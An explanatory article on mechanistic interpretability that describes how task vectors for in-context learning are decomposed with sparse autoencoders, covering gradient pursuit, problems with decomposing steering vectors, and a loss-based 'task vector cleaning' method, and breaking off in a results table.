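# Sparse autoencoder features for detecting and executing in-context tasks

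## Task vectors, sparse autoencoders and the setting of the experiments

In in-context learning, a language model infers a task from its prompt and performs it, with no change to its weights. Given "hot → cold, big → small, fast →", a model will usually continue with "slow" without being told to give opposites. In 2023, two research groups found that a model processing such a prompt forms an internal vector that represents the task, called a task vector. Inserting this vector while the model processes a prompt without examples is often enough to make it perform the task. The vector consists of a few thousand numbers, and inspecting them one by one does not show how they encode "give the opposite".

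Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues (2025) set out in *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning* to break task vectors into parts that a person can name. They used sparse autoencoders (SAEs), auxiliary networks that rewrite a model's internal activity as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned dictionary. They report two kinds of features that matter for in-context tasks. Task-detection features are active where an example completes the task, and task-execution features are active just before the model has to complete it. The work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a neural network's behavior by what its internal parts do.

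### One prompt, token by token

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at every token it predicts the next one. The prompts in these experiments look like this:

```
Follow the pattern:
hot → cold
big → small
fast →
```

Each worked pair is a demonstration. The last input, "fast", is the query, and the model must supply its output. Kharlapenko and colleagues sort the tokens by role:

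| Token type | Which tokens | In the antonym prompt |
|---|---|---|
| prompt | the opening instruction | "Follow the pattern:" |
| input | the last token before each arrow | "hot", "big", "fast" |
| arrow | the separator | each "→" |
| output | the last token before each newline | "cold", "small" |
| newline | the line break after a pair | the ends of the first two pairs |

Any remaining tokens go into an "extra" group. For instance, if a capital city's name takes up two tokens, only the second counts as the output, and the first is "extra".

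The roles matter because these models process each token using only that token and the ones before it. At the arrow after "big", the model has access to "big" but not "small", so its activity there has to contain the information for predicting "small". Both words are available once the model reaches the next token, "small".

At each token position the model maintains a running vector, the residual stream. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on one position at a time. In the notation of Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, slightly simplified, a layer does this:

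$$x_{\text{mid}} = x + \sum_{h} \text{attn}_h(x), \qquad x_{\text{next}} = x_{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x_{\text{mid}})$$

where $h$ runs over the layer's attention heads, the separate units that make up its attention part. Everything here is addition. A researcher can therefore add a vector from outside at some layer, and the later layers will process it along with the rest.

### Making and using a task vector

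To make a task vector, Kharlapenko and colleagues run the model on a batch of 16 prompts for one task, each with 16 demonstrations, and record the residual stream at the arrow tokens in one chosen layer $\ell$. The task vector is the mean of those recordings:

$$v_{\text{task}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} x^{(\ell)}_{\rightarrow,\,j}$$

The arrow after "hot" and the arrow after "big" hold information about different words. Averaging removes most of that information and keeps what the arrows have in common, including the task. To use the vector, the authors take a zero-shot prompt, which contains a query but no demonstrations, and add $v_{\text{task}}$ to the residual stream at its arrow in the same layer. This works best in the middle layers. For Gemma 1 2B, the small open Google model on which they did most of the work, they chose layer 12 of 18.

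The idea has two parents, and their recipes differ. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, proposed that in-context learning splits into two steps:

$$T([S, x]) = f(x;\, \mathcal{A}(S))$$

Here $T$ is the whole model, $S$ the demonstrations and $x$ the query. The early layers compute a vector $\mathcal{A}(S)$ from the demonstrations alone, and the later layers apply it to the query without going back to the demonstrations. This separation isn't obvious, because attention gives every layer access to both the demonstrations and the query. The experiments enforced it by running the demonstrations with an irrelevant dummy query, taking the residual stream at the last arrow after layer $L$, and writing it over the residual stream at the arrow of a prompt that held only the real query. Over 18 tasks and seven models, this procedure kept around 80–90% of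 ordinary in-context accuracy, while the same models without the vector reached 10–20%.

Those are averages, and results on some tasks are much worse. With Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, English-to-Spanish translation fell from 76% correct to 26%. A test with conflicting tasks is perhaps more persuasive. The authors gave a model demonstrations of one task and inserted the vector of another. With demonstrations of the past tense and a vector for the "-ing" form, the model produced the "-ing" form 95% of the time.

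Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, built their vector from attention heads. They first looked for the heads that matter, by running the model on prompts with shuffled outputs, where "hot" might go with "small" and no rule is there to infer. Into such a run they inserted one head's average output from proper prompts, and they measured how far the probability of the right answer rose. The heads with the largest rise, averaged over tasks, form a set $\mathcal{H}$ (ten heads in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters). The function vector for a task is the sum of their mean outputs on that task:

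$$v_t = \sum_{h \in \mathcal{H}} \bar{a}^{\,t}_{h}$$

Todd and colleagues add this vector to the residual stream, whereas Hendel and colleagues overwrite the stream with theirs. Adding it raised GPT-J's average zero-shot accuracy on six representative tasks from 5.5% to 57.5%, counting only queries that the model answers correctly when given ten demonstrations. They also noticed that the chosen heads attend mostly to the output tokens of the demonstrations, an early hint that the task information comes from those tokens.

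Kharlapenko and colleagues follow neither method exactly when they make the vectors they decompose. They average the full residual stream and add the result. Todd and colleagues tried nearly the same method as a baseline, averaging the stream at the last token of each prompt, and got only 9.5% zero-shot accuracy in GPT-J. That figure understates how well the method can work, because it comes from one fixed layer, about a third of the way up the model. On antonyms, the plain average reached 24.3% when they added it at layer 12. Still, the vectors studied here are cruder than function vectors, and some of what they contain may have little to do with the task.

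*Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) gives a stricter criterion: a task vector has formed only if inserting it brings performance close to that of the full prompt and above the zero-shot level. The plain average in GPT-J would fail this test. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) describes the mechanism as still poorly understood and conjectures that a task vector is a linear combination of the demonstrations in the prompt. Researchers still use task vectors as tools. For example, *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) builds one for understanding negated sentences.

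### Sparse autoencoders

Individual neurons are a poor unit for explaining a neural network. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) describe one neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. They suspect the cause is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction in activation space, with the directions overlapping slightly. If only a few concepts are present at once, it should be possible to identify them from the activations.

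A sparse autoencoder attempts the recovery in two steps. The encoder turns an activation vector $x$ into a much longer list of feature activations $f$, most of them zero. The decoder turns the list back into an approximation of $x$:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one feature's direction $d_i$, so $\hat{x}$ is a constant plus a weighted sum of directions. The function $\sigma$ decides which features count as active. Early designs used the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, introduced SAEs with the JumpReLU, which sets everything below a learned positive threshold $\theta$ to zero and leaves the rest alone:

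$$\text{JumpReLU}_\theta(z) = z \cdot H(z - \theta)$$

with $H$ equal to 1 for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones.

A toy case shows why the threshold helps. Suppose the residual stream has two dimensions and the dictionary has three features, with directions $d_1 = (1, 0)$, $d_2 = (0, 1)$ and $d_3 = (0.6, 0.8)$. Let $x = (3, 4)$, which is $5\,d_3$. The encoder measures how far $x$ points along each direction, and the raw measurements are 3, 4 and 5. The first two are nonzero only because $d_1$ and $d_2$ overlap with $d_3$.

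| Activation function | Feature activations | Reconstruction | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 3, 4, 5 | (6, 8) | 25 |
| ReLU, after subtracting 4 from each measurement | 0, 0, 1 | (0.6, 0.8) | 16 |
| JumpReLU, threshold 4.5 | 0, 0, 5 | (3, 4) | 0 |

The plain ReLU activates two features that should be off. Subtracting a constant turns them off but leaves the correct feature far too weak. The JumpReLU determines whether a feature is active separately from how strongly it is active.

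There is another perfect reconstruction in this example, $3\,d_1 + 4\,d_2$, and the reconstruction error alone gives no reason to prefer either. That is the job of the sparsity penalty. Rajamanoharan and colleagues train on

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|f(x)\|_0$$

where $\|f\|_0$, the L0 norm, counts the active features and $\lambda$ sets the price of each. At $\lambda = 0.1$ the one-feature answer costs 0.1 and the two-feature answer 0.2. Older SAEs penalise the sum of the activations instead, the L1 norm, which is easier to train on but makes every active feature a little too small: in the toy case the best weight for $d_3$ would drop from 5 to 4.95. The count has a difficulty of its own. A tiny change in a threshold usually changes nothing in the loss, so ordinary gradient descent has nothing to follow, and the authors had to estimate the gradient from activations that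 fall close to the threshold.

Sparse autoencoders never decompose a real model's activations perfectly. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained sparse autoencoders with up to 34 million features on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and they accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. The rest is error, some of which may affect the model's behavior.

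A transcoder has the same encoder and decoder structure as an SAE, but it is trained to reproduce an MLP's output from that MLP's input. Dunefsky and colleagues wanted to trace how features in one layer give rise to features in another, which is hard when there is an MLP in between because each feature spreads over many neurons. Replacing the MLP with a transcoder turns this step into a sparse sum. Transcoder features seem no harder to understand than SAE features. In a blind comparison, the authors judged 41 of 50 transcoder features interpretable, against 38 of 50 from an ordinary SAE.

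### Reading a feature from its texts

Training a sparse autoencoder produces directions without labels, so researchers work out what a feature represents by running a large body of text through the model, collecting the passages where the feature is most active, and looking for what they share. Kharlapenko and colleagues do this on their training text, sampling passages from successive bands of activation strength. Dunefsky and colleagues call the method an imperfect but reasonable proxy.

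Features match their labels least well at low activation. Bricken and colleagues examined a feature that responds to Arabic script. Arabic makes up only 0.13% of the tokens in their data but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active. The share is 98% where the activation is strong and 25% where it is very weak. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a similar feature, which activates most strongly on text about nuclear weapons and more weakly on text about international conflict in general. A label based on the passages that activate a feature most strongly may therefore not fit the feature at the strength it has inside an arrow token.

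Texts also show only when a feature is active, not whether the model uses it. Templeton and colleagues therefore trust an interpretation only if the concept is reliably present when the feature is active and changing the feature changes the model's behaviour to match.

### Steering, ablation and task loss

Two common ways to change a feature are steering and ablation. Steering adds a multiple of the feature's direction to the residual stream, which tests whether the feature can cause a behaviour. Ablation removes the feature's contribution, usually by setting its activation to zero, which tests whether the model was relying on the feature in a given prompt. A feature can pass one of these tests and fail the other.

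*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a problem with using ablation to select features in models where a handful of activations are enormous and most of the variation lies along a single direction. The features with the largest ablation effects, it finds, often merely reconstruct that direction, and which features these are depends on the random seed of the SAE's training run.

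The usual measure of the effect on a task is the task loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct output. If steering raises the probability of the correct output "slow" from 1% to 50%, the loss falls from 4.6 to 0.69, a drop of 85%. Kharlapenko and colleagues count the loss on output tokens only and mostly report it relative to the loss on the same prompt without steering.

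Loss registers improvements that accuracy misses, which is useful with a small model, but it can also fall when a vector only promotes the right kind of word. A vector that made every capital city more likely would lower the loss on "France →" even if it had no bearing on which capital belongs to which country. Todd and colleagues provide some evidence of how much of a task vector's effect is of this kind. They converted each function vector into a distribution over words, then built a new vector to match only the top 100 of those words. With the new vectors, accuracy fell from 48.2% to 4.8% on antonyms and from 83.2% to 58.1% on capitals, so promoting the right kind of word accounts for much of the accuracy on capitals.

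### The tasks and the dictionaries

Kharlapenko and colleagues use 23 tasks, most of them from the collection of Todd and colleagues, with three list tasks of their own.

| Group | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Factual recall (8) | country to capital; location to continent, country, language or religion; person to language or profession; football player to position |
| Grammar and word relations (6) | singular to plural and back; present tense to simple past, past perfect or "-ing" form; antonyms |
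| Translation (6) | English to French, Spanish or Italian, and each of these to English |
| List position (3) | first, second or last element of a four-element list |

All of these tasks are single-step mappings that a competent model can mostly do already, so the demonstrations only have to indicate which one to apply. The authors acknowledge that they depend on this, writing that discrete task features can exist only if in-context learning works by classifying the task rather than learning it afresh from the prompt. An invented rule with no counterpart in the training data might have no corresponding feature, and none of the 23 tasks uses such a rule.

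For Gemma 1 2B, the authors trained their own dictionaries, three for each of the 18 layers: an SAE on the residual stream, an SAE on the attention output, and a transcoder for the MLP. They trained each one for about three hours on about 150 million tokens of FineWeb, a public collection of web text. They used an older design, the Gated SAE, in which a separate gate determines which features are active, and then converted the results to JumpReLU form by choosing thresholds that reproduce the gate. They also trained SAEs for Phi-3, a small Microsoft chat model, on text that Phi-3 generated, much of it math problems written as conversations.

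For Gemma 2, the researchers used existing SAEs from *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), a release of more than 400 JumpReLU SAEs covering every layer of the 2B and 9B models.

| Model | Source of the dictionaries | Training text | Layer of the task vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1 2B | the authors' own | 150 million tokens of FineWeb | 12 |
| Phi-3 | the authors' own | text generated by Phi-3 | 18 |
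| Gemma 2 2B | Gemma Scope, about 16,000 or 65,000 features | 4 or 8 billion tokens | 16 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Gemma Scope, about 16,000 or 65,000 features | 4 or 8 billion tokens | 20 |

The Gemma Scope dictionaries were trained on at least 26 times as much text as those for Gemma 1 2B, the model behind the most detailed results. A missing or muddled feature in Gemma 1 2B may therefore be due more to the dictionary than to the model. All four models are also small and old by now. According to *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026), a successor suite, Gemma Scope 2, covers the Gemma 3 family from 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

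With these dictionaries in hand, the hypothesis under test takes a definite form. For each task there should be a small set $F$ of features and a weight $a_i$ for each of them such that

$$v_{\text{task}} \approx b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i \in F} a_i\, d_i$$

where the approximation has to hold for the vector's effect on the task loss, and not merely for its position in space. Simply passing the vector through the encoder does not produce such a set, so the weights have to come from somewhere else. The hypothesis also makes two separate demands. $F$ must be small, and its members must be specific to the task. A task vector could turn out to be a short sum of generic features, for "this is a list" or "a pattern is repeating", and then it would be sparse without any part of it meaning "antonym".

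## Passing a task vector through a sparse autoencoder, and why it fails

Kharlapenko and colleagues first tried the obvious method, which was to give the task vector to the SAE as if it were an ordinary activation and see which features were active. Their earliest experiments, in August 2024, used Phi-3 Mini (3.8 billion parameters) and focused on antonyms and translating single words from English to Spanish. At each layer, they steered zero-shot prompts with four vectors and compared the task loss.

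| Vector | How the team made it |
|---|---|
| Original task vector | Average the residual stream at the arrow tokens |
| Reconstruction | Pass the original task vector through the SAE |
| Task vector on reconstructed activations | Pass each arrow's activation through the SAE, then average the results |
| Gradient pursuit | Approximate the original vector with about 40 features, choosing them without the encoder |

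The original antonym vector started to work around layer 13 and the translation vector only around layer 17, perhaps because the model represents translation more abstractly. Reconstruction weakened the antonym vector considerably and almost destroyed the translation vector. The other tasks tested gave similar results.

The reconstruction was also hard to interpret. It had about 100 active features, and in some cases the strongest 30 or so were dense features, which are active on a large share of all tokens regardless of topic. Others responded to repeated patterns, which any list of word pairs contains. The features with some visible connection to antonyms were mostly hard to find among these. One such antonym-related feature was active on a passage about the federal government and individual states, another on a comparison of successful and unsuccessful employees, and a third on computer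 code that defines a list called "likes" and then one called "hates".

Steering with one of these relevant features lowered the loss nearly as much as steering with the whole reconstruction. The reconstruction is a weak baseline because it had lost much of the original vector's effect, but the result suggests that the dictionary contained a useful direction and that the encoder gave it too little weight relative to the other features.

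In Gemma 1 2B, at the layer where its task vectors work best, the reconstructions had a little over ten active features on average. Most of these were still irrelevant to the task, and reconstruction still noticeably reduced the task vectors' effect on the loss. The hundred active features in Phi-3 may therefore be peculiar to its dictionaries, but the reduced effect occurred in both models.

### Gradient pursuit

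In Google DeepMind's *[Full Post] Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team*, Lewis Smith keeps an SAE's dictionary but replaces the encoder with a method he calls inference-time optimisation, which computes the weights separately for each vector. This looks like a good fit for task vectors, because the encoder may fail on a vector unlike its training data even if the dictionary's directions could still be the right ones.

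Finding the best combination of, say, 40 features from a large dictionary is an NP-hard problem, so practical methods choose features greedily. The simplest, matching pursuit, takes the direction with the largest inner product with the vector, subtracts that part, and repeats the procedure on the remainder. It never goes back to correct a weight, which is a problem when directions overlap. Gradient pursuit does. With $v$ as the vector to approximate, $D$ as the matrix of feature directions and $a$ as the list of weights, all zero at the start, each round goes as follows:

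1. Compute the remainder, $r = v - Da$.
2. Find the feature whose direction has the largest inner product with $r$, and add it to the selected set $S$.
3. For each feature in $S$, compute $g_i = d_i \cdot r$, and set $g_i = 0$ for all the others. Moving the weights along $g$ reduces the error fastest.
4. Replace $a$ by $a + \eta g$, with the step size $\eta$ given below.
5. Set any negative weight to zero.

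The step changes the reconstruction by $\eta c$, where $c = Dg$. The new squared error, before the last instruction, is

$$\|r - \eta c\|^2 = \|r\|^2 - 2\eta\,(c \cdot r) + \eta^2\|c\|^2,$$

which is smallest at $\eta = (c \cdot r)/(c \cdot c)$.

The toy dictionary from the previous section, with directions $d_1 = (1, 0)$, $d_2 = (0, 1)$ and $d_3 = (0.6, 0.8)$, illustrates the correction. For $v = (4, 4)$ the exact two-feature answer is $d_1 + 5\,d_3$.

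| Round | Weights on $d_1$, $d_2$, $d_3$ | Remainder | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0, 5.60 | (0.64, −0.48) | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.64, 0, 5.60 | (0, −0.48) | 0.23 |
| 3 | 0.64, 0, 5.22 | (0.23, −0.17) | 0.08 |

The third round selects $d_1$ again, so it adds no new feature. It lowers the weight on $d_3$, which was too large after $d_1$ was added.

On ordinary activations, gradient pursuit preserved more of the language model's performance than the encoder did with the same number of active features. The two methods largely agreed on strongly active features, but in the case that Google DeepMind plotted, their weights for weakly active ones were barely correlated. In *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)*, Leask, Nanda and Al Moubayed (2025) later used matching pursuit to build the dictionary itself from activations, adding those that it approximated worst with the existing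 entries.

It did not solve the problem for task vectors. Besides the 40-feature version on Phi-3, Kharlapenko and colleagues tested it on Gemma 1 2B with targets of 5 and 20 features, where it could not keep most of the task vector's effect.

### A close match can lose the task

Gradient pursuit minimises $\|v - Da\|^2$, the squared distance between the vector and its approximation, which does not measure how well the approximation performs the task. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a task vector consists of a dense feature with weight 30 and an antonym feature with weight 3, at right angles to each other. Its squared length is 909. An approximation that drops the antonym feature has a squared error of 9, about 1% of the squared length, so it does well on this objective despite losing the only part of the vector that concerns antonyms.

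Something like this probably happened in Phi-3. Pursuit picks the features with the largest contributions first, and in some cases the top 30 or so were dense, which left room for only about ten others among the 40 allowed.

How much an error matters depends on what the later layers do with it. For a small error $e = \hat{v} - v$, the change in the task loss $L$ is approximately

$$L(\hat{v}) - L(v) \approx \nabla L(v) \cdot e .$$

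An error at right angles to the gradient barely affects the task loss, even if it is longer than an error along the gradient that does real damage. Squared distance depends only on an error's length and ignores its direction. The single antonym-related feature must have been a poor geometric match for the task vector, yet it did nearly as well as the full reconstruction. The team eventually addressed the problem by fitting the weights directly to the task loss.

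The team had some success with gradient pursuit elsewhere. *sae features for refusal and sycophancy steering vectors* describes a direction in Phi-3 associated with refusing harmful requests. Two features reproduced this direction well enough to match or improve its effect, though the evaluation was small and the team says it may not be robust. They found no sparse combination that reproduced the effect of a sycophancy vector in Gemma. Geometric matching can therefore be good enough for some vectors, but the method gives researchers no way to predict which ones.

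### Decomposing a difference between activations

In November 2024 a more general diagnosis appeared. Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, argue that SAEs give misleading decompositions of steering vectors, and suggest that this may explain the failure with task vectors. A steering vector is any vector used for steering, and theirs are differences. They run the model on pairs of prompts that contain the same multiple-choice question but end in different answers, one showing the desired behaviour and one not, and average the difference in activations:

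$$v_{\text{steer}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\left(x_j^{+} - x_j^{-}\right)$$

Their main example is corrigibility, a willingness to accept correction, in the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 2B. They took the vector from layer 14 and decomposed it with a Gemma Scope SAE of 16,384 features. Then they gave the same SAE a vector of zeros. Since a zero vector contains nothing, a correct decomposition would have no active features. These are the features that appear in the top five for both vectors:

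| Feature | Activation, corrigibility vector | Activation, zero vector |
|---|---|---|
| 4888 | 95.04 | 89.06 |
| 15603 | 36.34 | 35.94 |
| 7589 | 18.89 | 19.80 |
| 2350 | 11.35 | 10.74 |

Nearly all of the apparent decomposition of corrigibility comes from the SAE itself. Subtracting two similar activations leaves a vector much shorter than either, so the encoder's bias $b_{\text{enc}}$ outweighs the vector's own contribution. In repeat tests with six other behaviours, including sycophancy and refusal, features 4888 and 15603 ranked highest every time.

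Making the vector longer does not help. Ordinary activations contain what Mayne and colleagues call default components, which are present whatever the prompt. For instance, activations are normally very negative along feature 4888, and the encoder has a bias of 86.20 that cancels this and keeps the feature near zero. Subtraction removes the default component from the steering vector, but the encoder still adds the bias. Multiplying the vector by a constant cannot restore the missing component.

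A steering vector may also work partly by reducing the activation of some features, which an SAE cannot represent because it allows only weights of zero or more. In the corrigibility data, 51.2% of the features active on either positive or negative prompts were more active on the negative ones. For each of the seven behaviours, between 44 and 58 of the 100 features with the largest differences were more active on the negative prompts.

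A negative weight can also reappear as a positive weight on the wrong feature. Feature 14004 is strongly active on the negative corrigibility prompts and not on the positive ones, so the steering vector should have a negative weight on it, but the SAE gives it zero. Feature 3517 points in nearly the opposite direction (cosine −0.82), so subtracting one unit of 14004 adds 0.82 units along 3517. Feature 3517 then becomes active in the decomposition, although it is rarely active on either kind of prompt.

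Gradient pursuit avoids the encoder bias, but the version above sets negative weights to zero, so it still has the sign problem. Allowing negative weights would not be enough by itself, because "less of 14004" and "more of 3517" describe almost the same change. Mayne and colleagues propose encoding the positive and negative prompts separately, then subtracting the feature activations. The SAE then receives only ordinary activations and the differences can have either sign, but there are two reconstruction errors instead of one.

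Google DeepMind had already tried something similar in GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model, with a vector for steering text towards weddings. Encoding the positive prompt and the subtracted prompt separately gave a vector that was notably worse than the original at medium steering strengths and slightly better at small and large ones. Adding only the top three or five features from the subtracted prompt to a vector built from the positive prompt improved it drastically, and the researchers could not explain why.

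Encoding activations before comparing them has since become common in SAE-based steering, according to *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026). In *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) instead train a small SAE on activation differences, without a decoder bias. Differences are then the SAE's normal input, and its dictionary can include a separate direction for a reduction in a concept.

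### How much of this applies to task vectors

The encoder's bias is less of a problem for a task vector than it first appears, because a task vector is a plain average with nothing subtracted from it. We can write the activation at one arrow as $x_j = c + t + s_j$, where $c$ is the default component, $t$ is the part due to the task, and $s_j$ is whatever is specific to that arrow, such as the word before it. Averaging shrinks only $s_j$, so a task vector should be somewhat shorter than a typical activation, but much longer than a difference in which $c$ has cancelled out. The default component along a feature such as 4888 still offsets the encoder's bias. The Phi-3 results fit this account. If the bias had dominated the input, the antonym vector would have produced much the same features as a vector of zeros, and there would be no reason to find "likes" and "hates" among them.

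Task vectors may have nearly the opposite problem, in that they contain too much default material. Dense features would then accurately describe a vector that consists largely of what all arrow tokens, or even all tokens, have in common, but they would not describe the task. Since the arrow in a zero-shot prompt already has its own default component, adding the task vector would add that material a second time.

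The sign problem changes too, because if each activation is a sum of features with nonnegative weights, so is their average, and the task vector can be represented without negative weights. Negative weights could still be needed to reproduce the best possible intervention. That intervention may have to change the activation at the arrow token of a zero-shot prompt into the one found in a prompt with demonstrations. The change is again a difference between two activations, and may involve removing features as well as adding them. Mayne and colleagues raise a related possibility, that the same vector reduces one feature in prompts where it is active and increases an opposing feature in prompts where it is not. If so, no single decomposition would be correct for all prompts.

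According to Kharlapenko and colleagues, the failure occurs because a task vector combines information from many residual streams, so it does not resemble any single activation the SAE was trained on. This could matter because the encoder has thresholds. Suppose a feature measures 8 at one arrow in four and 0 at the rest, and its threshold is 3. Encoding each arrow and then averaging gives the feature a weight of 2, but averaging first gives a measurement of 2, which is below the threshold, so the encoder sets the feature to 0.

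The team tried both averaging the activations before encoding them and encoding them before averaging, and the two orders performed similarly. This is evidence against averaging as the main cause of the failure, because the SAE receives only ordinary activations when encoding comes first. The test isn't decisive, because both versions were starting points for later optimisation against the task loss, which may have evened out a difference between them.

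Ordinary reconstruction error is a plausible alternative explanation, and Mayne and colleagues report that the team blamed it for the poor translation results. Errors that vary from one arrow to the next shrink when averaged. But if the dictionary has no good direction for "translate into Spanish", the SAE loses the same part of the activation at every arrow, and averaging cannot restore it. In that case, no encoder or order of operations would help, and neither would gradient pursuit.

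### Subtracting prompts with shuffled pairs

A reader of the team's forum post on the Phi-3 experiments suggested computing a second average from prompts with the same format but randomly matched pairs, then subtracting it from the task vector before decomposing it. The reader thought this would be a stronger baseline and asked whether the team planned to try it, but the team did not reply there.

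The suggestion directly addresses the problem of dense features. Prompts such as "hot → small, big → cold" have the same arrows, line breaks and repeated layout as the real ones, so their average should contain nearly the same default component and the same features for repeated patterns. Subtracting that average would leave mostly what depends on inputs being matched to the correct outputs.

But the result would be a difference between activations, so all the problems that Mayne and colleagues found would apply. The vector would be short, it would have no default component to offset the encoder's bias, and its feature weights might be negative. A sound version of the test would encode the real and shuffled prompts separately and then compare their feature activations.

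It would also have to account for what shuffling leaves intact. If "France" is paired with "Tokyo" and "Japan" with "Paris", every output is still a capital city, and the model can still learn from the prompt that a capital should come next. Subtraction would remove that part of the task vector along with the formatting. It should remove less of the task for antonyms, where the right answer depends much more on the pairing.

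## Task vector cleaning: fitting a sparse decomposition to the task loss

Kharlapenko and colleagues kept the SAE's dictionary but replaced gradient pursuit's geometric target with the task loss. Their method, task vector cleaning, adds a candidate vector to the residual stream on zero-shot prompts, measures the task loss, and adjusts the vector's feature weights to lower it. A penalty on the weights removes features that reduce the loss too little.

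The method relies on task vectors having a purpose that a researcher can score, which most activations lack. For example, an antonym task vector should make the model continue "fast →" with "slow". Every step from the feature weights to the probability of "slow" is differentiable, so each weight has a slope, the rate at which the loss changes as that weight increases.

### The algorithm

For one task and one layer, cleaning goes as follows:

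1. Encode the task vector with the SAE. This gives each feature a starting weight $a_i$, zero for most of them.
2. Decode the weights into a vector, $v(a) = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i a_i d_i$.
3. Write 24 training pairs as zero-shot prompts and add $v(a)$ to the residual stream at each arrow.
4. Compute the task loss on the outputs, plus a penalty on the weights.
5. Update the weights with Adam, a form of gradient descent that scales each weight's step by the recent size of its slope.
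6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until the number of active features has stayed the same for 50 updates.
7. Evaluate the final vector on 24 further pairs.

With $x_j$ as a query and $y_j$ as its correct output, the quantity to minimise is

$$\mathcal{L}(a) = -\frac{1}{24}\sum_{j=1}^{24}\log p\big(y_j \mid x_j,\ v(a)\big) + \lambda \sum_i |a_i| .$$

The first term is the task loss under steering. The second is the L1 norm of the weights times a coefficient $\lambda$. Only the weights change, while the language model and the dictionary stay as they are. In pseudocode:

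```
a = encode(task_vector)
count = active(a); unchanged = 0
repeat up to 1000 times:
    v = decode(a)
    loss = task_loss(train_pairs, add v at arrow) + lam * sum(|a|)
    a = adam_update(a, slopes of loss, rate 0.15)
    if active(a) == count:
        unchanged = unchanged + 1
    else:
        count = active(a); unchanged = 0
    if unchanged == 50: stop
report task_loss(test_pairs, add decode(a) at arrow)
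```

The pseudocode in the paper lacks the line that increases the counter, so a literal copy would always run for 1,000 updates. The paper's runs on Gemma 1 2B stopped after 100 to 200 updates, which took about 40 seconds. Larger training batches slowed the method a great deal and hardly improved the features.

To see how the penalty selects features, suppose $\lambda = 0.02$ and three features are active at the start. All numbers in this example are invented.

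| Feature | Weight | Slope of task loss | Slope with penalty | Weight after one update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | 3.00 | −0.08 | −0.06 | 3.15 |
| Short words | 2.00 | −0.01 | +0.01 | 1.85 |
| Repeated pattern | 2.00 | 0 | +0.02 | 1.85 |

The penalty adds 0.02 to the slope of the loss for every positive weight. The slope for the antonym feature is still negative, so its weight grows, which lowers the total loss. The repeated-pattern feature has no effect on the task, so only the penalty changes its weight. Adam's first step equals the learning rate regardless of the slope's size, so all three weights move by 0.15. If the slope of the task loss stays at zero for the repeated-pattern feature, its weight reaches zero after 14 updates.

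The weight on the feature for short words also falls to zero, even though the feature helps slightly. Each unit of weight adds $\lambda$ to the total loss, and this feature lowers the task loss by only 0.01 per unit. As the antonym feature's weight grows and "slow" becomes more likely, each further increase lowers the task loss less. The weight settles where the slope of the task loss has flattened to −0.02.

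Cleaning can reweight or remove the features that the encoder found, but it probably can't add ones the encoder missed. Kharlapenko and colleagues include the JumpReLU threshold in the decoder, so a feature below its threshold adds nothing to the vector and gets no gradient from the task loss. They describe the search space as having 10 to 100 dimensions, which is consistent with searching only the initially active features.

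The method did not work when it started from random weights instead of the SAE's encoding. This is likely because a random start activates many irrelevant features at once, and 24 examples provide too little information to rule them out. The encoder's weights were a poor measure of how much each feature of a task vector matters, but they seem to be good enough for selecting candidate features.

### Results on Phi-3 and Gemma 1 2B

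In Phi-3, cleaning reduced the number of active features in the SAE reconstructions from roughly 100 to between 8 and 15. On antonyms and English-to-Spanish translation, the cleaned vectors lowered the loss more than the original task vectors did. The team judged a large share of the surviving features related to the task. One example is a feature for translation into English, which is active on text introducing the meaning of a Latin phrase.

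Some dense features also remained after cleaning, and removing them made the vectors much worse. A cleaned vector therefore includes parts that a person cannot name. The dense features may be compensating for the constant $b_{\text{dec}}$, which decoding always adds, or setting a general level of activity that later layers depend on at an arrow.

The counts for Gemma 1 2B are harder to reconcile. In the 2024 experiments, cleaning left 5 to 15 active features at layer 12 for most tasks. The later paper reports only that a plain reconstruction has more than ten active features on average, which could mean almost no reduction, but it also reports that cleaning removes up to 70% of active features. These figures can be consistent if many reconstructions had well over ten features, or if the two sets of runs used different settings. It is safe to say that cleaning yields a short list of features,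 but it is less clear for this model than for Phi-3 how much shorter that list is than the encoder's own.

Kharlapenko and colleagues then compared cleaning with the alternatives at each layer of Gemma 1 2B. They steered zero-shot prompts and averaged the relative change in loss over all tasks.

| Vector | Effect on the task loss |
|---|---|
| Original task vector | strongest in the middle layers |
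| Cleaned task vector | about the same as the original up to layer 14 |
| SAE reconstruction | noticeably weaker, and absent on some tasks |
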